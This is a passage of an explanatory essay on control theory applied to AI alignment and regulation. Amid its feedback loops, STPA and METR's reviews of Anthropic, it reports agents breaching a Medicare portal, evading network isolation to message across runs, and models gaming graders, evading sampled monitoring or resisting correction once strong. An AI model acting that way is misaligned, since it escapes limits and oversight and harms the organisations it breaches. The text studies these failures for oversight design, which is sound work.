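The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because of distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo, and that the adaptive system had caused the break-up. It recommended a heading display for the control room and medical screening for vertigo. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a later review by Barshi, Statler and Orr, puts more weight on the organisation. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experimental equipment, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control had alerted Adams to possible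 control problems and false data. The reviewers think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also think the final oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the adaptive system when he switched to manual control.

Adaptive control continued to be used after the crash. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with such a system. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances in a detailed simulation and used later theory to develop a new design (*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*). NASA borrowed ideas from the X-15 for its Space Launch System rocket, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a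 Platform for Knowledge*.

### Feedback during self-improvement

An AI system that keeps learning after its release poses a similar problem, because people want to control something that is changing. In *continual learning*, a model's weights keep changing in response to new experience. In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system helps to build a more capable version of itself, which then helps to build the next.

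Some alignment researchers think people would have to give such a system exactly the right values before the process starts, because even a small error might end in disaster. In February 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this view leaves out feedback. A rocket launched towards Mars with no steering would almost certainly miss, because tiny errors at launch become enormous over the distance. Spacecraft get there by measuring and correcting their course on the way. Millidge therefore wants developers to start with a reasonably well-aligned model and keep correcting it.

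The proposal has three parts:

| Part of the loop | Millidge's suggestions |
|---|---|
| What to measure | evaluations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, simulated situations, the model's internal activity |
| What to adjust | the weights, through further training or direct editing, and the activations, through steering |
| How often | after each round of self-improvement, with the system paused if possible |

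The tests should cover as many independent kinds of misalignment as possible, and the adjustments should be able to correct each of them. Developers would have to know the direction of each adjustment's effect, but not exactly how the adjustment works. For example, they would have to know that an adjustment meant to make a model more honest will not make it less honest.

AI is easier to control than a falling stick because developers can pause training between rounds, whereas nobody can stop gravity while deciding how to move their hand. If developers test and correct every version before it builds the next, the delay is zero when counted in rounds, even if the tests take a month. Where a pause is impossible, Millidge expects rounds that involve extensive retraining to last weeks or months, which would still leave time for people to take part. But pausing helps only with faults that the tests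 can find. If a fault shows up two versions later, the delay is two rounds, however long each pause was.

The equation from the start of this section shows how much feedback could achieve. Suppose a model's deviation from its intended values grows by 10% per round. Over 20 rounds without correction, an initial deviation of 1 grows to 6.7, and one of 2 grows to 13.5. With current readings and k = 0.6, the deviation halves every round, so both shrink to almost zero and the precision of the starting point hardly matters.

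Feedback removes the need for a perfect starting point, but the sensor must be accurate for as long as the process lasts. If the tests always read 5 units too high, the same controller settles at a deviation of −6, much as the faulty thermometer left the room too cold.

It also requires a fixed standard. Suppose each version drifts by one unit in the same direction, and developers raise an alarm only if a new version differs from its predecessor by more than two. They will never raise the alarm, even though after 50 rounds the model will be 50 units from where it began. A penalty for drifting from a reference model has the same weakness if every round uses the latest model as its reference. Using an AI system to check its successor could fail the same way if each version steers the next one toward resembling itself.

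### What control theory leaves unknown

Readers who replied to Millidge mostly agreed that feedback would be important, but objected mainly that nobody knows the dynamics of self-improvement. Spacecraft engineers can calculate a course to Mars and how a thruster will change it, but alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how an AI's values change. One reply called control theory a framework at best, because most of the proposal depends on finding out things that researchers have been trying to learn for years.

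Millidge answers that simple controllers often work on systems nobody can model accurately, particularly when the system stays near its target. The thermostat and the PID survey support this. But the engineers who installed those controllers had a reliable measurement and knew which way the actuator pushed. In AI training, even the direction of an intervention's effect can be uncertain, as when signs of hacking increased after Google accidentally penalized written reasoning.

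Another objection was that feedback addresses the easier part of the problem. Control theory is useful when a controller has limited power to move a system towards a known target. In AI alignment, the target is vague and there is no reliable measure of how far a model is from it. If there were, developers could train the model to reduce that distance. The objection is right that control theory cannot supply the measure, but it goes a little too far. Training takes time, has side effects and may not have lasting results, so a developer with a perfect measure would still have to decide how strongly and how often to correct the model.

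Self-improvement may also proceed in jumps, with a new version of an AI system differing sharply from the last. A small gain in ability might make a new kind of behaviour possible. Millidge relies on the fact that many complicated systems behave almost linearly near a stable point, but after a jump, measurements from earlier rounds would be a poor guide to the next correction. Smaller rounds would help if behaviour changes gradually with ability, but not if even a small step can cross a threshold.

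The most serious objection concerns systems whose goals are wrong from the start. Many pessimists expect an AI system to accept correction while it is too weak to gain from resisting, and to resist once it is strong enough. This worries them more than the growth of small errors. While the system was weak, tests of its behaviour would show little or no error. By the time they showed one, the actuator might no longer work, as with a deviation that has passed the limit of 10. Millidge's plan assumes that the model starts out willing to accept correction and that the feedback keeps it willing. Better tests of the model's motives would strengthen that assumption, but more frequent tests of its behaviour would not.

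### Does training last?

How often developers need to measure depends on how quickly further training changes a model. Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence from experiments comparing versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. In the coding task, reversing a model's belief about its grader shifted the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points in the earlier version and by 78 in the later one.

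The models' other preferences changed much less. The tendency that grew was the one that would help a model score well, as Apollo Research's mathematical framework predicts. This is worse for a controller than random drift, because random changes would sometimes cancel out, whereas training pushes in the same direction every round.

A test result can go out of date within one run. Here, someone who had tested only the earlier version would have badly underestimated how far the late one would follow its grader. The run included no safety training, so it does not show how quickly later training would erode values that developers had deliberately instilled.

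An ordinary test might have missed the change. Whenever the grader seemed to reward honesty, the late version looked more honest than the earlier one, much as the output in the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues looked settled while the gain was drifting. Each round of Millidge's loop would therefore need tests that alter the model's beliefs. Developers would have to avoid using some of these tests to choose or train the next version, so that training does not select for passing them.

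## Companies and regulators as controllers

Somebody has to run those tests, read the results and have the authority to act on them. For most AI systems, that is first the company that built the system. Regulators, courts and legislatures then act on the company. Engineers who study accidents in aviation and other dangerous industries describe such hierarchies as stacked control loops.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

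The best-known theory of this kind is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Older methods explain an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure a worker. Leveson instead treats safety as a constraint that a controller must enforce, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control and can happen even when every part works as designed.

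The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company that tried to prevent theft by installing a device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Ferries in Washington state carried the cars with their engines off, so the device disabled the cars, which brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

A similar interaction destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could switch off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which the software's requirements did not mention, and the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In STAMP, every controller relies on a *process model*, a representation of the system's current state, and the lander's process model wrongly indicated that it had already landed.

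Controllers also form a hierarchy, in which operators answer to managers, managers to executives, companies to regulators, and regulators to legislatures. Rules, budgets and orders go down the hierarchy, while reports, inspection results and accident data go up. Leveson and Thomas count insurance, culture and the courts as safety controls, alongside redundant parts and interlocks.

This account is usefully broad, but an investigator can therefore describe almost any accident afterwards as inadequate control. People can use STAMP to decide where to look for causes, but not to predict which accidents will happen.

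### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, uses this account to look for dangers in advance:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the *hazards* that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint, that aircraft must keep a minimum distance.
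2. They draw the control structure, which records who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. They go through every command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out why each unsafe command might occur, and why people or machines might fail to carry out a safe one.

In the third step, the analysts ask the same four questions about each command. Suppose the command is to shut down an AI agent that has started leaking private data:

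| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | the agent keeps running and leaking |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | a false alarm shuts down an agent that a hospital depends on |
| It comes at the wrong time | the shutdown comes after the data has gone |
| It lasts for the wrong time | the company restarts the agent before fixing the fault |

This routine makes it harder to skip cases that seem unlikely. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes they did and many more. Because Leveson and Thomas helped develop STPA, independent comparisons would be more convincing.

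### STPA applied to AI

Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. The frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, in which the company commits to adding certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability.

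Mylius applied STPA to a company that uses an AI agent for its own research and wants to stop the agent from leaking code. One unsafe command was a late shutdown. The staff responsible might delay because they are under commercial pressure to finish a project, believe closer monitoring will be enough, or lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The agent might also persuade a human auditor to approve suspicious work. Testing the model alone would reveal none of the organisational causes.

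The evidence here that STPA finds more than other methods is weak. Mylius compared the results with an earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes. But the analysis identifies questions that an if-then commitment leaves unanswered, such as who can overrule the person who is supposed to act on it.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, drew up a table of ways AI can weaken each part of a control loop. They applied it to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. Human supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with information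 from other sources. They can change the agent's instructions, add or remove search terms, or have people screen the flagged chats again.

Working through the loop produced these scenarios, among others:

| Part of the loop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Controller | the supervisors rely on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its errors |
| Actuator | new search terms take so long to approve that suspects have changed their code words |
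| Controlled system | the agent ignores an order to flag a certain word because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff |
| Sensor | the agent predicts which chats the supervisors will sample and follows instructions only in those |

In the third scenario, the agent's judgement is better than the order. Supervisors who see only disobedience have the wrong process model, so they may force the agent to comply and then miss more threats than before.

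Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not yet fully address systems with several interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves or change their own training, or settings with no single controller. They also leave out the management and regulatory layers above the supervisors. They consider it an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no adequate control structure exists for a system, the analysis could at least reveal this before anyone builds it.

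After a period without accidents, regulators may conclude that a safeguard was unnecessary and relax it. This is like removing a heater because the room is warm. Leveson has found that safety controls often decay in this way until some event exposes several weaknesses at once.

### What evaluators can see

A company's managers can study its models directly, but a regulator needs somebody to report on them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does some of this work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.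 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This doubt matters even though METR agreed with the conclusion. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an assessment rates 95% of safe models "low risk", but also 60% of dangerous ones. After a "low risk" rating, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 6.6%. If the assessment rated only 5% of dangerous models "low risk", that chance would fall to 0.6%. METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibilities that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

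Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,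 to avoid helping competitors. The company therefore became more observable to METR, but a regulator who reads only the published version still has to take much of the assessment on trust.

Even with good access, the two organisations could disagree about a reading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold cannot reliably trigger protections if the company alone can decide whether a model has reached it.

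Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's own sensors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 records of evaluations for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. The search found three in which the model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering records to share with METR in August, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of them, which contained a fourth case from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

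### The Medicare breach

Another case reveals where such delays arise. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent found a way to run its own instructions on a server behind an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives a timeline, drawn from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

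| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | the agent gains access | 0 |
| mid-August | OpenAI discovers the activity in a review of earlier training and evaluations | about 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | the agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | the agency notifies Australia's signals intelligence directorate | 89 |
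| 22 September | the agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

About 58 of the 96 days passed before OpenAI noticed, 26 while it investigated, and 12 inside the Australian government. A law requiring faster reporting could shorten only the 26 days of investigation. Shortening the first 58 days would have required better monitoring at OpenAI or on the government's own servers, and the last 12 could have been shortened by little more than sending the email to the right office.

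OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Control engineers face the same trade-off when they filter a noisy sensor, because averaging over more readings makes the result more accurate but delays it. A company can avoid part of this trade-off by sending a rough warning at once and the details later.

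Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". Albanese also called the direct effects minor, so the delay seems to have done little damage this time. But if the harm had been growing by 10% a week, readings 96 days old would have been too old for any proportional correction to work.

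Noticing a problem early is not enough if nobody understands it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a separate series of incidents in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs meant to stay separate. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. The company had removed the board but not whatever had led the agents to build it.

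### Rules before release and penalties after harm

Regulators can act before a system causes harm or afterwards. In the first approach, which engineers call *feedforward*, the controller acts on a predicted disturbance, as when someone turns up the heating because the forecast is cold. Safety tests, licences and compulsory safeguards are feedforward when they apply before a model's release. Fines, lawsuits and orders to withdraw a model are *feedback*, because they respond to what has happened.

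Feedforward control avoids the delay of waiting for harm, but it depends on an accurate prediction. A heater that acts on a wrong weather forecast can overheat the room, and a release test may miss dangers its designers did not think of. Feedback can deal with unexpected dangers, but only after someone has been harmed, and only if someone notices while people can still repair the damage. Engineers therefore often combine the two, so that feedback only has to correct what the prediction missed.

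Liability works partly in both ways. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The incentive is weaker if courts cannot trace the harm to the company, or if the damage would cost more than the company owns.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that by the time people understand an AI system's effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before there is much evidence about the disease. When harm spreads, waiting multiplies the damage, whereas the burden of an early safeguard usually just adds up.

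For example, suppose regulators suspect a fault that, if real, does $1 million of damage in its first month. A safeguard would prevent the damage but costs $2 million a month. Regulators can impose it now or wait six months for conclusive evidence. If the monthly damage stays constant, waiting costs at most $6 million, less than the $12 million the safeguard would cost. If the damage doubles every month, it totals $63 million, so imposing the safeguard now is cheaper on average when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 19%. For a twelve-month wait, that threshold falls to 0.6%.

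The answer depends on the assumed growth rate, which regulators will seldom know in advance. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that precaution gives up too many of the benefits of new technology. They would reserve precaution for risks likely to spread quickly, especially where an AI system is closely connected to other systems. For instance, regulators might tighten a safety standard when interim test results indicate a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results.

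The European Union's AI Act uses both kinds of control. It imposes requirements on high-risk systems and provides for record-keeping, monitoring and incident reporting. Officials can amend some provisions without passing a new law. Kolt and colleagues point out that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a system to the high-risk list or remove one. The Act has sensors and actuators, but no stated rule connecting them. Kolt and colleagues think the lack of a rule may be an advantage, since detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. But it also makes the EU's response harder to predict for companies and the public.

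### Slowing AI development down

If a controller is too slow, people can make it faster or slow down the system it controls. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to improve its most advanced models more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work.

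Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and letting the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait is meant to keep one round of development from starting before people have checked the last. Suppose a company needs four months to build a model and evaluators need six months to check one. Every two years the company will build six models, but the evaluators can check only four. A two-month wait between models makes each cycle six months long, so the evaluators can keep up. But if AI cuts the building time to one month, each cycle takes three months, and the company will build eight models in two years while the evaluators can still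 check only four.

A fixed wait is therefore open-loop control, like the boiler on a timer. A closed-loop wait would end when the evaluators had finished and somebody had accepted the results. The incidents above suggest that 60 to 90 days could be too short for some faults. OpenAI took about 58 days just to notice the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took much longer to find its fourth case. Dedicated tests of a new model should find faults faster than chance discoveries in old records, but they will not find all of them.

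Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long they take to build their systems and how long others need to check them. This would show whether the gap was growing, though it would not slow anyone down. They also want a named person to answer for each important decision, and a supervisor with the authority to stop the company. They argue that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop currently belong to different parties. For example, independent evaluators can warn a company but cannot stop it.

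They compare a stop rule with the limits at which stock exchanges halt trading. An exchange sets these limits while markets are calm, so nobody has to make the decision during a panic. They would treat the authority to order a stop as only a claim until somebody had used it or tested it under independent observation.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and revise that limit over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). To pass each limit, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The limit would work like a safe set whose boundary moves outwards only when the controller has improved.

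Such a limit requires a measure of capability. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and perfect prediction gives 1.

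Perplexity has an advantage as a sensor because developers can forecast how it will change. Its logarithm is the error that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text, and Kolt and colleagues note that this error falls predictably as developers use more data, more computing power and larger models. A company could therefore estimate when its model would reach a limit on perplexity. But Kolt and colleagues also note that particular abilities remain hard to predict and can appear suddenly, so a model might gain a dangerous skill while its perplexity barely changed.

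Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised a related objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The formula allows one simple way to game the measure. Suppose a developer merges the two tokens in the example into one, and the model gives that token a probability of 1/16. The model's perplexity rises from 4 to 16, so it looks weaker, although it predicts the same text equally well. Evaluators can prevent this by measuring per character instead of per token.

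Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to deal with. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and train it to complete tasks instead, which may make it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, more of this training made models side more with their graders. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore encourage the training most likely to produce models that are hard to test. Adding measures of performance on real tasks would help, although companies could hold back their models' performance on those too.

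### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A large company can more easily pay for evaluators and lawyers and withstand long waits than a small one can, so strict rules may protect it from competition. In control terms, the companies are the controlled system, and the measures and limits a regulator adopts are the sensor and target. The leading companies can influence both because they know most about their models.

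The charge is a good reason to examine who writes the details, but it does not settle whether the plan would work. A wait that applied only to much stronger models would slow the leading companies most and give their rivals time to catch up. Rules that required every developer to pay for the same audits would be more likely to protect the leaders. A government could reduce the risk of capture by setting the limits itself and paying for the evaluators, but it would still have to decide what the limits should be.

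Others in the industry reply that companies should improve their engineering and submit to independent evaluation instead of slowing down. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the case for evaluation, but they see a problem that no company can solve alone, because one that pauses may fall behind rivals that continue. Investment adds to the pressure. Anthropic alone had entered computing agreements worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have checked each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites.

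### The objection from complexity theory

All these proposals assume that regulators can roughly predict how a rule will affect the industry. Complexity theorists doubt this. They study systems of many interacting parts, such as cities and financial markets, in which a small change can have a large effect and a large change can have almost none. Kolt and colleagues think AI and its surroundings have these properties. Damage can also spread between connected systems, as when a power cut disrupts the internet, which then causes further power cuts.

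In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) adds that companies change their behaviour in response to rules. Paz imagines a regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk AI systems used in hiring. A company splits its system into several smaller ones, each below the threshold for the strictest rules. The company passes every audit, but the combined process still discriminates, and the harm is now harder to find. Smaller firms that cannot afford the paperwork leave the market.

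Suppose a rule prohibits any system that accepts applicants from one group at less than 80% of the rate for another. A company uses three systems in a row, each with a ratio of 85%. All three comply with the rule, but the overall ratio is 0.85³, or about 61%.

Paz's scenario is an illustration, and the paper gives no data on how often companies respond this way. The mechanism is plausible, though, and resembles reward hacking. Leveson and Thomas disagree about the theory involved, and consider basic system theory sufficient for engineering, even for designing organisations. They regard complexity theory as a later development for explaining adaptive behaviour in nature and society. Their view fits an organisation whose members mostly share its goals better than it fits a company that gains by meeting the letter of a rule while avoiding its purpose.

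Paz rejects the word "control" and would treat each rule as an intervention whose results nobody can fully foresee, but still proposes continuous monitoring, feedback and revision. Paz also wants regulators to test rules in simulations and to measure system-wide results as well as each company's compliance. Kolt and colleagues similarly want institutions to be "feedback-driven processes" that adapt to new information while preserving society's overall goals. Because manual checks cannot cover so many systems, they think automated oversight may be necessary, which would also give regulators more of the variety of responses that Ashby's law requires.

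Both papers therefore object to fixed rules and confident predictions, but they keep the feedback loop. They drop the engineer's assumption that the actuator's strength is known. If a small rule can have a large effect, a regulator cannot calculate in advance how strict to make it. Kolt and colleagues recommend acting early and at scale, but strong corrections based on old measurements can overshoot, while weak ones may not keep up with a growing harm. If the harm grows slowly enough, a regulator can reduce the risk of overshooting by making rules easy to reverse and measuring their effects before tightening them further.

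In the hiring example, the regulator could revise its rule to measure the final ratio, which is 61% here. The company might then move one of the three stages to a recruitment agency that the rule does not cover, and the regulator would have to find that out too.

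## Populations that respond to being steered

Companies may change their behaviour to get around a rule. People who use an AI system also change what they do in response to it, usually without trying to outwit anyone. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app's advice adds to the traffic that the app is meant to predict.

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, list five ways in which controlling a population differs from controlling a machine. A navigation app can illustrate all of them:

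| Difference | In the navigation app |
|---|---|
| The controller aims at the combined effect of many people's actions | the operator wants short queues, whoever is in them |
| The size of the population varies | drivers join and leave the roads all day |
| The act of control changes the system's own equations | once drivers follow the app, a model of how they used to choose routes is out of date |
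| The data come from a loop that is already closed | traffic records include the effects of the app's earlier advice |
| The population's statistics must stay predictable | commuters need to know roughly how long a trip usually takes |

The heated room raised none of these problems. Its walls did not lose heat at a different rate because somebody had installed a thermostat.

### Equal treatment and equal impact

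A controller that aims at a combined effect may serve some individuals badly. Suppose a lender offers up to $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone else. This rule treats all applicants alike, but if one group has lower incomes, more of its members will default on a $50,000 loan, and the lender will refuse them from then on. Over time, the group loses much of its access to credit.

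The lender could instead set each person's limit at three times their salary. Someone earning $12,000 could borrow $36,000, and someone earning $60,000 could borrow $180,000. The rule treats the two borrowers differently, but more of the low earners may repay their loans and build a credit history.

Zhou and colleagues use this example to separate two goals. *Equal treatment* concerns a single pass through the loop, in which everyone should get the same information and the same result. *Equal impact* concerns the average of each person's results over many passes. If y(j) is a person's result in round j, the average

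(y(0) + y(1) + … + y(k)) / (k + 1)

must approach a fixed number as k grows. That number must be the same for everyone and must not depend on how things stood at the start.

American civil rights law contains both ideas, and they can conflict. The city of New Haven gave all its firefighters the same promotion exam, then discarded the results because pass rates differed by race. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city.

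Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 households from 2002 to 2020 to show that a lender could achieve equal impact. They based household incomes on census figures for three racial groups. The lender offered mortgages of 3.5 times income. It approved everyone for the first two years, then retrained its scoring formula each year on past default rates and on whether a household earned more than $15,000. The three groups' default rates fell to similar levels.

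This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each household drew a new income every year, so the simulation left out long-term poverty, which is much of the problem. Default rates also measure only how borrowers fared, not who could borrow. In a sample formula from the paper, a household earning $15,000 or less scores at most zero, below the cut-off of 0.4, so the lender would refuse it even if it had never missed a payment.

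### A correct total with unpredictable shares

Equal impact requires that the starting conditions eventually stop mattering. Integral action, which removed the last of the error in the heated room, can prevent this. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) studies a central authority that shares out a limited resource, such as electricity. The authority measures only total use and broadcasts one signal, such as a price. Each user then decides at random whether to take the resource, with probabilities that depend on the signal.

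In their example, the authority wants five of ten users to be active. Five users tend to be active when the signal is high, and the other five when it is low:

| Signal | First five users | Other five users | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| well above 5 | 97% | 3% | 5 |
| between 1 and 5 | 2% | 3% | 0.25 |
| well below 1 | 2% | 98% | 5 |

The total is on target in both the top and the bottom row, so the average error is zero and nothing moves an integral controller from one to the other. In 2,000 simulated runs, the average total was correct, but a user's chance of getting the resource depended on whether the controller's internal sum started at 50 or at −50. Users could not see or influence that number.

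Fioravanti and colleagues also tested a controller that discards 1% of its accumulated sum at each step. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the starting value is left, and a user's long-run share was the same from both starts. However, this controller leaves a small error in the total, as the simplest heater rule did.

Researchers proved that integral action rules out a guarantee of predictable shares under fairly ordinary conditions, including that users choose from a finite list of options. Other such loops may favour one group less strongly than the example, in which the two groups respond in opposite ways. But the result matters to a company that wants to promise each customer a certain share in a contract. The researchers list one of their own earlier designs among the affected systems. To keep a city's pollution on target, it broadcast a price to hybrid cars as a signal for when to switch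 to electric power.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system's predictions can steer people even if it gives them no instructions. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the loan becomes harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative* and analyses what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that its predictions have influenced.

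Suppose that when the bank predicts θ defaults per hundred loans, an average of 10 + e·θ occur, where e measures how strongly the prediction affects borrowers. The bank first predicts zero defaults, then uses the average it observes in each round as its prediction for the next.

| Round | Observed defaults, e = 0.5 | Observed defaults, e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
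| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

With e = 0.5, each retraining halves the distance between the prediction and 20, where the prediction matches the result because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With e = 1.2, each retraining raises the prediction, until nearly every borrower defaults and the formula no longer applies.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining settles if the population's sensitivity to the model is below γ/β, where γ is the least curvature of the function scoring the model's errors, and β limits how abruptly that function's slope can change. For the squared error used here, the two are equal, so the condition is that e is below 1. In a simulation based on real credit data, applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines to get better scores. Retraining settled after a few rounds when they responded weakly but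 diverged when they responded strongly.

Economists discussed the same problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one possible forecast will still come true after it is published, provided the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If forecasts and outcomes share the same bounded range, the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

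If people's response to a forecast jumps abruptly, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once they respond. Suppose a road jams whenever an app predicts that it will be clear, and stays clear whenever the app predicts a jam. Retraining the app will make it alternate between the two predictions forever. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may randomise can still make accurate forecasts even then, and can find them efficiently. The app could switch at random between putting the chance of a jam slightly above and slightly below 50%, and the road would jam about half the time, as forecast.

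### Why a stable prediction may be a bad one

When the bank's predictions settle at 20 defaults per hundred borrowers, they are correct, and its data give it no reason to change them. But if the bank had set its interest rate as though nobody would default, only 10 in a hundred would have defaulted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model receives there do not contradict its predictions.

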